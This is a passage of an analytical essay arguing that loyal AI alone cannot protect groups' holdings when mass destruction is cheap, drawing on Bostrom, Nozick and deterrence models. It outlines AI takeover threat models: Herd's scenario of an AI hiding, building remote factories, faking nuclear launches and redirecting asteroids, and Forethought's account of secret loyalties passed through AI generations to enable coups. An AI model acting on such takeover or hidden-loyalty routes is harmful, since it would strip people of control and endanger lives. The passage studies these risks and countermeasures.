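Suppose that one of the 1,000 groups becomes perfectly safe by closing its dangerous laboratories, vetting its staff and telling its AI never to help with a weapon. The world's chance of surviving the year rises from 36.77% to 36.81%. Bostrom similarly writes that when the danger comes from many small actors, one actor's decision to be more cautious does basically nothing.

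A group can also protect itself with what it already owns by threatening to retaliate or by building defences. Step 2 is false if either works well enough against every attacker, so showing that one does would help a defender of the sufficiency case most. Bostrom thinks threats of punishment are inadequate against the apocalyptic residual, even if every attacker could be certain of getting caught.

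The danger could come from people who want power, or who fear that others will take it, as well as from people who want devastation. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, describes this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He assumes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, and that it obeys whoever is in charge of it. Such AGI would be close to individually aligned AI.

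The first owner of such a system could try to prevent anyone else from building one, which alignment researchers call a *pivotal act*. Herd thinks the first owner probably won't. If AI improves fairly slowly, an early system would have to hack rival projects to sabotage them, then monitor everyone closely to prevent new ones. That could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owner may be too afraid to try.

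More and more people would then own AI that can improve itself. Sooner or later, one of them could tell it to hide, build its own factories and take over. The factories could be underground, or far from Earth if necessary. The methods Herd lists include faking messages to set off nuclear launches and changing the paths of asteroids. An owner might accept this destruction in order to act before someone else does, even without wanting it for its own sake.

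Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would do better if nobody attacked. The players face this choice only once, so nobody can punish an attack in a later round. In Herd's version, the number of players also keeps growing.

A commenter thought this was contradictory. If the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must have been feasible, and if a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker cannot suppress new rivals. One reply was that a pivotal act might be possible but would kill many people. Decent owners might delay it until it would kill even more, or until the worst owner did it instead.

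Another commenter doubted that attackers have so large an advantage in most fields, and thought biotechnology came closest. If so, Herd's argument might apply to pathogens but not to war in general. One such field would still be enough for step 1, as long as an attack there could destroy most of what others hold.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that the world could survive a handful of very powerful AI systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely, and that none of the commenters' solutions seemed workable. Even assuming solved alignment, Herd's remaining hope was that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI would see the danger, declare a global moratorium on building more, share the benefits widely, and use their own AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

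### What someone would have to restrict

Bostrom considers four ways to keep a vulnerable world from devastation: restricting technology, changing what people want, preventive policing and global governance. Only changing what people want could work without restricting what others do, and with some weapons it would have to reach everyone who might use them. This is good support for step 3. Bostrom says that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but slowing a few dangerous lines of research might not be.

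Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance which ones are black balls. Such a map could narrow the restrictions, but someone would still have to keep researchers away from the dangerous technologies, including researchers who don't believe the map.

Separate action by each state might not be enough, even though governments already restrict what people inside their borders may own. Bostrom's distinction between preventive policing and global governance explains why. In *preventive policing*, a state's police watch people within its borders closely enough to intercept anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. *Global governance* gets states to cooperate with each other even when they have strong reasons to refuse.

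In the world of easy nukes, a country with perfect police could protect its cities from its own citizens but not from a bomb built across the border. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to prevent its malicious use. A state might refuse the necessary controls because its constitution protects privacy or because it highly values personal freedom. Its reasons could be admirable, but everyone else would bear the risk.

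Domestic police also offer little protection when the state itself is the danger. In a scenario Bostrom calls "safe first strike", whichever country attacks first destroys the other's weapons and survives fairly well. Both would prefer that neither attacked, but each has reason to go first. Better surveillance of citizens wouldn't remove that incentive, and a government with more control at home might find it easier to fight.

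Bostrom's most extreme version of preventive policing is a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would intervene when it detected something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

He also describes milder measures for particular dangers. For example, governments could let a few closely monitored companies make DNA instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it. Such measures would protect against only some black balls, but they would still restrict what others may possess, which is enough for step 3.

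### The cost of the police

Near-complete policing could itself destroy what people own. Liberal critics worry that a world government with such powers would crush dissent to stay in control, and would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. States have caused many of history's worst famines and massacres inside their own borders. The critics add that a government able to solve a problem may not want to, since governments routinely subsidise farming in ways economists have long considered wasteful.

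The earlier model can include this risk. Suppose that a world authority makes all 1,000 groups harmless but has a 1% chance per year of ruining everything itself. The chance of surviving 50 years is then about 60%, roughly the same as with a harmless police force that misses ten groups. This is still much better than no policing, but the authority would be worse than no policing if only two or three of the groups had been able to destroy anything in the first place.

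Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny but says almost nothing about the other downsides of stronger governance, partly because he considers them well known. Hanson objects that researchers who look for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the far future should look for unfamiliar harms there too. He also fears that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to compare two extreme but unlikely disasters, one that more governance would prevent and one that it would cause. He suggests improving governance so that people get more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

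These are strong reasons to hesitate before establishing collective enforcement, but they don't save the sufficiency case. If destruction is cheap and enforcement is also dangerous, groups have two ways to lose their shares. The objection doesn't depend on a safe solution existing. Collective enforcement could be necessary for keeping shares and still never be established. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, and Bostrom estimates that eliminating most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

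### From restriction to collective control

A restriction that binds only volunteers would leave out the groups that most need restraining. Policing works only if it misses very few destroyers, so the rules have to cover people who reject them. Covering those people is one of the two parts of the definition of collective enforcement.

Step 5 follows from the definition of collective control, because by step 2 no group alone can ensure that everyone's holdings survive. The households along the river would exercise the same kind of control if they agreed to let an inspector enter any yard and stop the owner from dumping.

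The control could be quite narrow. An agreement to suppress doomsday weapons wouldn't decide who earns wages, which companies grow or whom a government serves. Bostrom likewise says that the hypothesis supports only the capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to resolve disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. A defender of the sufficiency case could therefore claim instead that loyal AI and a narrow police force are enough together. This may be reasonable, but the defender would be giving up the claim that groups need no further collective control.

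The other half of step 4 has a gap, because rules that bind everyone need not be made jointly. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower could be dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. *Pivotal Act Intentions* warns against a single AI team planning to shut down all its competitors by force, partly because the team would feel pressure to act rashly before its competitors could stop it. The essay still allows that some institution might have the job of shutting down runaway technologies, but argues that it matters who does it.

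If one power makes the rules alone, step 4 is false as stated, and people are not collectively in control. The sufficiency case still fails, because every other group keeps its share only while that power allows it. The conclusion in step 6 should therefore be that, under cheap destruction, loyal AI preserves shares only with collective control or for as long as a ruler allows it.

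## Collective enforcement, collective control and who holds the power

Whether a restriction on everyone amounts to collective control, as claimed in steps 4 and 5, depends on who enforces it. The table lists seven ways to stop people from misusing dangerous technology, starting with the one that needs the least shared authority.

| Form of enforcement | Who makes the rule? | Does it bind groups that never agreed? | Can a group leave? |
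|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Each group, for its own holdings | Only when they attack | There is nothing to leave |
| Threats between two rivals | Each rival, for the other | Yes, but only the rival | Not from the rival's threat |
| Alliance | The members | Only when they threaten a member | Usually |
| Exclusion from trade | Those who refuse to trade | Only by making refusal expensive | Yes, if it can do without the trade |
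| Paid protection agency | The agency, by contract with its customers | Only in disputes with customers | Yes, while the agency has competitors |
| Treaty with inspections | The states that sign | No | Usually, after giving notice |
| Single sovereign | The sovereign | Yes | No |

### Where enforcement becomes collective

A lack of consent can't be what makes enforcement collective, since even self-defence uses force on someone who never agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) uses the term "fundamental coercive power" for power that does not rest on any consent from the person it affects. States have this power, but so does a shopkeeper who pushes a robber out of the door.

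Collective enforcement needs rules that people make jointly and that bind everyone. A treaty doesn't bind states that refuse to join or that withdraw, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. A dictator can bind everyone but makes the rules alone. Enforcement therefore becomes collective when a treaty's signatories impose its rules on states that refuse to sign, or when a sovereign answers to the people it rules.

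Real cases can be harder to classify. Suppose 190 states ban a pathogen and refuse to sell food or medicine to the ten states that won't join. Nobody forces the ten to sign, but if they can't feed their people without trade, the ban binds them almost as firmly as a law. A defender of the sufficiency case could call this 190 separate decisions about whom to trade with. That would be fair if each state would keep up its boycott regardless of what the others did. If the boycott lasts only because the 190 states have agreed to punish anyone who breaks it, it looks much more like collective enforcement.

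Boycotts may also fail against the most dangerous groups. Nozick considers a boycott of an outlaw protection agency that attacks other people, and thinks it would work only on very optimistic assumptions about how little the outlaw could hide and how little the boycott would burden those who join it. A ten-person laboratory with a hidden pathogen needs few imports and has every reason to keep the pathogen secret.

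Someone also has to decide how much danger to allow in total. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 groups had a 0.1% chance per year of destroying everything. If people accepted a total risk of about 1% per year, ten groups could keep their dangerous laboratories and the other 990 would have to close theirs. No group can tell whether it is one of the ten by looking only at its own laboratory.

Nozick discusses the same problem with ordinary risks such as mining and running trains. To keep total risk down, a society might allow the most valuable risky activities and forbid others, but without a state, nobody has the ability or the right to make that choice. He hopes that people's separate decisions might keep the total low enough, but says that nobody has yet described how. Tradable permits would allocate the right to take risks through a market. Nozick calls such a scheme for pollution elegant,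 but regrets that somebody still has to set the total centrally.

This supports the claim that cheap destruction calls for a common decision. It doesn't show that people must make the decision jointly.

### Policing by a dominant power

Suppose a brewery on the river needs clean water for its beer, so it hires guards who stop every household from dumping. The river becomes clean enough to swim in. The households benefit from this enforcement but have no collective control, because they never agreed on anything and could not keep the river clean if the brewery closed or stopped enforcing the ban.

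A superpower that feared an attack with a pathogen might likewise shut down every foreign laboratory that could make one, and every other country would also become safer from those laboratories. Step 4 would fail here, because one state would have made the rule for its own benefit.

The brewery's guards care only about waste that spoils beer, so the protection would have gaps. A superpower would likewise have little reason to stop a weapon that could harm only other countries, and good reason to keep its own laboratories open. Other groups would be safer from one another but not from the superpower, and their own loyal AI might contribute nothing to that safety.

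### Nozick's protection agency

Nozick describes how a police force that covers everyone could grow out of people separately buying protection, without conquest or a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces his project to his encounter with the economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist who argued that even a minimal state violates people's rights. Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

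Nozick begins with people who have no government. They may defend themselves, punish wrongdoers and demand compensation, but they exaggerate the harm done to them and take too much revenge, which starts feuds that neither side can reliably end. Neighbours could promise to defend one another, but everyone would then always be on call, and a quarrelsome member could drag the others into his fights. People therefore pay specialists to protect them, and firms compete to sell protection.

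Sooner or later, two protection firms disagree about a dispute between their customers. If one firm wins every fight, the other firm's customers switch to it. If each firm wins near its own headquarters, people move or change firms until each firm has its own territory. If the firms are evenly matched, they eventually agree to obey a common court to avoid more expensive fights. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system. Nozick thinks protection is unlike other products because its value depends on how strong other people's protection is, so customers have little reason to stay with the second-best firm.

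A few *independents* still insist on enforcing their own rights. Suppose one of them decides who stole his cow by tossing a coin, and punishes the loser. According to Nozick, anyone may resist a procedure that is unfair, unreliable or not shown to be reliable, and customers may ask their firm to resist for them. The independents have the same right, but they are too weak to use it against the firm.

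The firm thus becomes the only judge of acceptable procedures without claiming any special right. In Nozick's words, "it acts correctly by its own lights". He calls this position a *de facto monopoly*. If the firm protects only paying customers, it is an *ultraminimal state*.

The ban leaves the independents worse off, because they can no longer threaten to punish customers who wrong them. Nozick argues that when people forbid a common activity for their own safety, they must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. If they forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, for example, they should pay whatever his taxis cost beyond what he would have spent on a car. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is usually to protect them from the firm's customers, at a reduced price if they can't afford the full one. The firm then protects everyone in its territory in some way, and Nozick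 calls it a *minimal state*.

He admits that the firm might refuse to pay. His account assumes that people generally do what morality requires, and he would have been more confident in it if he had found another incentive for the firm to pay.

The main objection is that the ban applies to independents who have not agreed to the firm's rules and may never have harmed anyone. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls the need to prohibit rival agencies a crucial obstacle for Nozick, because keeping others out of the market seems to violate their rights. Nozick replies that private enforcement puts other people at great risk and that compensation makes up for the ban.

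But Nozick also says that no theory of natural rights has yet specified how much risk one person may impose on another. In practice, the firm decides what is too risky and how much to pay. This looks worse in light of his argument that if people could do things to others without permission by paying just enough to make up for the harm, those who paid would keep the whole gain that a bargain would have divided. The independents are in a similar position to the people being paid, because they can't bargain or refuse.

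This objection is strong against banning an eccentric method of catching thieves, but much weaker against banning a doomsday weapon. Nozick thinks you owe a man nothing for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on you, and someone who brews pathogens in a city is doing much the same. Paying him to stop would also give other people a reason to start. A laboratory that makes vaccines with the same equipment has a better claim to compensation.

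An article in Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, objects instead that Nozick's stopping point is arbitrary. His account needs many people to stay outside the winning firm, but if the firm keeps attracting customers, everyone should eventually join it, leaving no independents to restrain. The objection matters less when destruction is easy, because a single independent with a pathogen would be enough to justify a ban.

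When mass destruction is easy, the trouble starts at an earlier stage, when the firms fight. In each of Nozick's three outcomes, somebody survives to take over the loser's customers. But a tiny firm that could release a pathogen doesn't have to win a fight, because the largest firm may be too afraid to start one. The large firm could prevent this only by acting before its rivals had such weapons. Otherwise, the firms' best hope might be to agree on a common court, which would mean making rules jointly, as in step 4.

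### Private security against AI misuse

Samuel Hammond imagines a similar market in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays on how AI may change government. He compares AI to cheap glasses that let everyone see through walls and clothes. People could get used to nudity, protect themselves with lead underwear and thicker walls, or ban the glasses and inspect everyone's pair. Hammond doubts that people could simply agree not to use them, because everyone would be tempted to look.

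If the American government adapts too slowly, Hammond expects it to break up or shrink to a few basic tasks, while private firms take over much of the rest, including security against the misuse of AI. He calls this the "techno-feudalist timeline". His model is the airport, where travellers accept face scanners and searches they would resent elsewhere. An airport can exclude anyone who refuses, and people who dislike the rules can travel by bus instead.

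In Hammond's scenario for the 2040s, private cities scan vehicles for contraband, test waste water for engineered pathogens and use electromagnetic weapons against drones. He offers the scenario as informed speculation to help people plan for different futures.

Private owners can often watch people more closely than a liberal government can. Hammond imagines, for example, an almost perfect lie detector. The American constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves to the state, but most private organisations don't have to respect that protection. A law against lie-detector tests at work would be hard to enforce if the test needed only a secret recording of an employee's face.

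This arrangement seems to need little collective control, because the owner makes the rules, residents accept them by moving in, and anyone may leave. But Hammond's private cities sit among roving militias, and few residents go outside except to travel between secure zones. Residents who can leave only by risking death have not given very meaningful consent to the owner's rules.

The gates also protect people only from dangers that must pass through them. A checkpoint can stop a truck carrying a bomb, and a wastewater test may give early warning of an outbreak, but neither stops a laboratory outside the city from releasing a contagious pathogen. To prevent that, the city would have to police people who never moved in, which would make it more like Nozick's dominant firm.

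Hammond doubts that such patchworks usually last. He argues that competing jurisdictions tend to conquer one another, merge, or make treaties with the neighbours that remain, much as feudal lands became nation-states. Private security may therefore be a stage on the way to common authority rather than a lasting alternative to it. However, Hammond thinks AI might make a high-tech anarchy viable, because private groups may adopt the technology faster than governments.

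### A narrow ban and broad control

Collective control can be narrow or broad. People have *narrow control* if together they can stop a few acts that would destroy what others own. They have *broad control* if together they can steer the economy, the state and culture to keep serving their interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about losing broad control. If easy destruction makes narrow control necessary, does it make broad control necessary too?

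There are good reasons to think that collective enforcement against destruction doesn't require collective control of everything else. Almost every government has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but governments have been much less successful at limiting greenhouse gases, which come from nearly everything an economy does. People who can agree to ban nerve gas may never agree on what wages, companies or films should be like. Inspections can also be narrow. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe technical methods for sharing particular facts without revealing all the underlying data. A laboratory might prove that it holds no banned pathogen without showing inspectors its other research.

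But dangerous technology is often useful too. An AI system that can design a pathogen may also be able to design a drug, so whoever decides who may use it also helps decide which companies grow. Narrow powers can also expand. Hammond recalls that American airport security was almost invisible before the attacks of September 2001. The checks and surveillance that followed outlasted the fear of terrorism, and governments have since extended them and used them against domestic threats.

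Nozick found a similar expansion in his own theory. Suppose a minimal state forbids risky acts by people who could not pay for an accident. His principle of compensation may require the state to pay the people the ban disadvantages, and they can spend the money on insurance. This amounts to public insurance for people who can't afford their own. The result surprised Nozick, who wanted a state that only protected people.

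The strongest link between narrow and broad control is the police force. Someone must pay its officers, supervise its commanders and be able to replace them. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that states serve people less well once they no longer need people's work or taxes. A police force that runs on AI and is funded by taxes on AI profits would be part of such a state. A ban on three pathogens, however well drafted, would not give citizens any influence over that force.

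Needing narrow control does not logically entail needing broad control, but in practice people need enough control over the state to keep the police working for them. That takes more than a ban on a few weapons, but much less than control over the whole economy and culture. The objection that destruction is easy therefore doesn't prove that *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, but it does weaken the reply that loyal AI makes further collective control unnecessary.

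### When the enforcer no longer needs people

Bullock and colleagues describe how an enforcer can fail using Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of state. An *absent Leviathan* is too weak to keep order or protect rights, while a *despotic Leviathan* is strong enough to crush the society it governs. When destruction is easy, people would lose their shares of influence to attackers under an absent Leviathan and to the state itself under a despotic one.

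AI could make surveillance much cheaper by analysing every camera feed as it comes in, but it could also help private groups create false identities, hide money and disguise what they are doing. A state might even fail in both ways, by watching ordinary people very closely and still missing a group that uses AI to hide.

Cheap monitoring can also change a law's effects. In 2022, the American road-safety regulator recalled Tesla's self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and police officers usually let it pass, but the software made every instance visible. Bullock and colleagues worry that such "perfect enforcement" would be oppressive, because many laws rely on people's judgement about when to apply them. If a government worded a ban on dangerous biology broadly to be safe, perfect enforcement could also shut down much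 harmless research.

In the past, a government that wanted to use its police against everyone had to persuade many people to help. Nozick relied on this when he argued that an openly aggressive protection agency would have a harder time than a state. Citizens often obey a state, pay its taxes and fight its battles because they think they should, but people who saw themselves only as an agency's victims would feel no such duty.

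*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could remove this protection. It points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A leader with robot soldiers and AI officials would not have to persuade them. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

Forethought describes three ways in which a small group could gain this power:

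- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could demand military AI that obeys him first. In one of Forethought's examples, a government in a hurry trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have its AI workers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems could pass it on until it reached the army's.
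- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a takeover.

People trying to seize power might not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

Solving alignment would not prevent this. If the user commands the police, individually aligned AI makes a coup easier. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Such an AI would have obligations to people other than its user, which is more than the sufficiency case assumes.

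Forethought does not think AI systems will obey leaders blindly by default, because many people will press for them to follow laws and ethical rules. It also thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. These countermeasures include buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

Forethought recommends that AI developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them alone. This is harder to defend when destruction is easy. If those capabilities include designing a pandemic, sharing them increases the number of groups that could start one. It would be safer to divide control of the police, for example by requiring several independent bodies to approve any large use of force, while limiting the ability to design such weapons to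 as few people as possible. But police under divided control may act too slowly in an emergency.

Forethought also advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development in one project unless they must do so to reduce other risks. Easy destruction could be one of those risks, so the advice allows central control but makes it harder to justify.

### When policing protects shares

A police commander could seize what groups own without destroying any of it, so almost everyone could lose their share even if nearly everything in the world survived.

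Suppose ten groups each start with 10% of the total. Without policing, there is a 2% chance per year that someone destroys everything. A police force cuts this to 0.1%, but each year its commander might seize everything the groups own.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of seizure | Expected total left after 50 years | Each group's expected share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policing | None | 36% | 3.6% |
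| Police under strong checks | 0.5% | 95% | 7.4% |
| Police under weak checks | 1% | 95% | 5.8% |
| Police under almost no checks | 3% | 95% | 2.1% |

All three police forces save the same amount from destruction. But for the ten groups, policing is worse than no policing once the yearly chance of seizure rises above about 1.9%. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The more likely destruction is, the more risk of seizure the groups should accept from a police force.

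Police can also reduce a group's share of influence without a coup. A country that earns most of its income from biotechnology could lose much of that income to a ban imposed in good faith that saves everybody else. Nozick's principle suggests that those who gain safety should compensate the country for at least part of its loss. Compensation would also give the country a reason to cooperate with inspectors, but the country can count on being paid only if the police, or whoever controls them, cannot refuse to pay.

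## Whether mutual deterrence can replace a common authority

A group that distrusts every police force could try to protect itself with threats. If everyone knows that it will ruin anyone who attacks it, most potential attackers should leave it alone, and nobody has to inspect their laboratories. In *decentralized deterrence*, each group prevents attacks by threatening to retaliate, with no common authority. Two farmers deter each other in this way when each knows that if he burns the other's barn, the other will burn his.

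If deterrence works well enough, a group can stop potential destroyers by acting only on its own holdings, contrary to step 2 of the objection. Its retaliatory weapons are part of those holdings, and it needs to use them on others only after they attack. The sufficiency case would then hold without collective enforcement, even if destruction takes few resources.

### A world where anyone can destroy anyone

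The purest form of mutual deterrence is the *unit veto system*, one of six models of world politics that the political scientist Morton Kaplan set out in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). The economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Theoretical systems and political realities*, a review of Kaplan's book, describes it as a system in which any actor, however small and weak, can destroy any other before being destroyed itself.

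Boulding thought the prospect of even the smallest nations owning H-bombs had inspired the model. He wrote that no international system had ever worked like this, but that the American West had perhaps come close briefly, when the Colt revolver let a weak man kill a strong one.

The saloon comparison favors deterrence because everyone there can see who fired, and the victim's friends usually survive to take revenge. A group that releases a pathogen may be impossible to identify, and the pathogen may kill the people who would have retaliated.

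Boulding was pessimistic about independent states in general. He argued in 1958 that destruction was becoming easier to deliver, which made states less able to survive, and that perhaps only a world state could now last. Independent states have survived since then. Kaplan (1961), in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, also warned that his models leave out most of what shapes real events, including leaders' personalities and new inventions, so the unit veto system is more useful as a definition than as a forecast.

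### When a threat is enough

A threat of retaliation deters an attack when

$$qL > g,$$

where $g$ is what the attacker would gain, $L$ is what it would lose if the victim retaliated, and $q$ is how much attacking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. If an attack would gain $10 billion and retaliation would cost the attacker $50 billion, the threat works as long as $q$ is above 20%.

In the simplest case, $q$ is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker. But victims sometimes blame the wrong group, so $q$ must measure how much attacking raises a group's chance of suffering retaliation. A group that is blamed for every attack has little reason to stay peaceful. If a group has a 40% chance of suffering retaliation when it attacks and a 30% chance when it stays peaceful, $q$ is only 10%, and the $50 billion threat fails to deter it.

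For $L$ to be large, the victim must still have weapons after the attack. A discussion of surprise attack on the blog Isegoria says the victim can ensure this by detecting the attack in time or by protecting its weapons well enough to survive a surprise. If neither side can do either, each has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. Loyal AI might help, because it could launch a counterattack after its owners had died. But if an attack destroys everything, as vacuum decay would, the attacker loses all it owns in the attack itself, so retaliation can't increase its loss.

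Deterrence also requires that the attacker have something to lose. When destruction is cheap, an attacker may own almost nothing. Against a ten-person laboratory, a country can threaten only ten lives and some equipment. That would deter most people, but it is tiny compared with the damage the laboratory could do.

Finally, the victim has to be willing to carry out the threat. Retaliation doesn't restore what was destroyed, so a victim who cares only about its own holdings may decide against it. It might still retaliate to stop further attacks, to build a reputation or for revenge.

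### Finding the attacker

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models conflicts, such as cyberwarfare, in which a victim can't be sure who attacked it. In the model, at most one of $n$ potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike a defender. The defender then sees some evidence, such as the location of a server or the style of malicious code. This evidence can suggest an attack that never happened, fail to reveal a real one, or point to the wrong culprit.

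The defender benefits from punishing the guilty party but loses from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who attacked. Each attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the added chance of retaliation multiplied by the harm retaliation would do to it, which is the condition above.

Real victims have blamed the wrong party. In 1998, the US Department of Defense discovered attacks from Abu Dhabi on military computers and at first attributed them to Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

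Baliga and his colleagues' formula for the defender's beliefs shows why a large number of potential attackers can be a problem for deterrence, though they don't prove a theorem about the effect of that number. Suppose an attack by Group A always leaves a certain chemical trace, while an attack by any other group has a 1% chance of leaving it. All the groups are equally likely to attack, and there are no false alarms. If investigators find the trace, the chance that Group A is guilty depends on how many groups there are.

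| Number of groups | Chance that Group A is guilty |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

Given the same evidence, a victim who wants to be 75% sure before retaliating would punish Group A in a world of ten groups but not in a world of a hundred. With 1,000 groups, the evidence would have to be more than a hundred times as specific to make the victim as confident as with ten.

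The model's main result is that one aggressive attacker weakens deterrence against all the others. If two groups' attacks look identical and both groups are equally likely to attack, the victim suspects them equally. If one becomes nine times as likely to attack as the other, the victim assigns 90% of the blame to the more aggressive group, and the other can attack with much less fear of retaliation.

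Some attackers deliberately create confusion about who is responsible. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was attractive to imitate because many people already suspected it of hacking.

Better forensics usually help, but Baliga and colleagues found exceptions. In one of their examples, the United States can see only that an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, which might be a false alarm. It retaliates two-thirds of the time, and North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. The Americans then learn to recognise code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only some of the attacks. When the code is missing, they become more doubtful and retaliate only a third of the time. North Korea responds by attacking more often, at a third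 of its opportunities.

A defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to retaliate more often than it will later want to, and loyal AI with firm orders might make such a commitment easier. But the best commitment does not always mean retaliating more readily after every sign of an attack. When strong threats prevent most real attacks, a larger fraction of ambiguous warnings are false alarms, so an AI ordered to act on all of them could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

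The model also makes deterrence easier than it would be if destruction took few resources. It assumes that a defender who knew who the culprit was would want to retaliate, and the defender always survives to do so.

### Groups that no threat stops

An *undeterrable actor* is one that no threat of retaliation stops, because it is hidden, is reckless, or wants the destruction. An actor that hides well enough brings $q$ close to zero. A reckless actor may not think about $q$ or $L$ at all, and for an actor that wants the world to end, $g$ may be larger than anything anyone could take away.

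Suppose that there are 1,000 groups, any of which could destroy everything, and that threats work perfectly on 995 of them. The other five are undeterrable, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of attacking. The chance that the world survives the year is

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%.$$

This stays the same however large the other groups' arsenals are. The chance of surviving ten years is about half of one percent.

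Deterrence still does a lot of good in this example. If each of the other 995 groups had a 0.1% yearly chance of attacking without it, the world's chance of surviving the year would be only 22%. The remaining danger comes entirely from groups that ignore threats, so reducing it requires stopping those groups from attacking successfully. A police force that disarmed four of the five would raise the yearly chance of survival to 90%.

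Even 59% is probably too optimistic, because the five would make the others harder to deter. As in the attribution model, victims would blame the five for attacks that someone else had committed, so a group that had stayed peaceful out of fear might decide that it could now attack without being caught.

The figure of five undeterrable groups out of 1,000 is invented, and the right number depends heavily on what counts as a group. A suicidal president needs many officials and soldiers to go along with the plan, at least until AI can replace them, while a suicidal biologist may be able to act alone. Five might therefore be too high for countries and too low for small laboratories.

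One way to extend deterrence to small groups would be to threaten their governments. Baliga and colleagues discuss a 2010 proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory, whether or not they approved it. A government has plenty to lose, so it would have good reason to police its own people, and no common authority would be necessary.

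Punishing governments for attacks launched from their territory is probably the best hope for decentralized deterrence against hidden attackers, but it depends on governments being able to catch them. If a government tries its hardest and misses one laboratory, punishing it afterwards won't undo the deaths. Attackers could also operate from a country they want others to punish. Baliga and colleagues warn that the location of a server is weak evidence of guilt, and that automatic retaliation on that basis would make victims more likely to hit the innocent.

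### Whether large attacks give themselves away

A more hopeful view of hidden attackers is that large attacks are often harder to hide than small ones, because they need more people, equipment and time. If the chance of detection rises quickly enough with the size of an attack, a rational attacker should avoid the most destructive attacks even when they offer the largest gains. Some computer security specialists call this the *attacker's dilemma*, because an intruder in a network has to avoid notice at every step, while the defender may need to notice only once.

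The more people a plot involves, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each person has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of ten people has about a 10% chance of exposure, and a plot of 200 has about an 87% chance. A government planning a surprise war would need thousands of people to help, and any of them might tell the intended victim. This risk of exposure could keep many rival powers at peace without a world police force.

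The argument works best when large attacks need large conspiracies. They may not when destruction takes few resources, since a laboratory releasing a pathogen could need the same ten people whether it kills a thousand people or a billion. Everyone would notice the larger attack, but perhaps too late, and they might still not know who was responsible.

AI could also replace most of the people who might leak an attack plan, and a loyal AI would have no reason to warn the victims. Other groups could make up for some of these lost warnings by using their own AI to monitor for attacks, particularly if an attack still required rare chemicals or a large supply of electricity.

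An owner of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would be harder to deter. The attacker's dilemma depends on victims being able to survive an attack, punish the attacker, and know roughly where to look for preparations. The owner might undermine all three assumptions by building factories underground or in space, as in Herd's scenario, and by inventing weapons that nobody was watching for. If the owner's important assets were out of reach, it would have little to fear from retaliation against the rest.

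The dilemma might keep the peace until someone built superintelligence, and for longer if everyone agreed not to build it. But that agreement would need enforcement against anyone who broke it or refused to join, so deterrence would not be keeping the peace alone.

### Retaliation on behalf of others

When an attack leaves no survivors in the victim group, only other groups can retaliate. They have a reason to, since an attacker who goes unpunished may attack them next, but each would prefer that another group took the risk. In a world of 1,000 groups, a promise that some group will avenge the victim may therefore not be much of a deterrent.

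The groups could make the threat of punishment much more credible by agreeing that everyone must punish any attacker, and that anyone who fails to do so will be punished too. This would be very close to collective enforcement, especially if they applied the rule to groups that had never accepted it.

Theories of the *balance of power* explain how groups might protect one another with less coordination. In these theories, states join forces against any state that becomes strong enough to threaten them all. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive, and that their concern for survival tempers their pursuit of resources.

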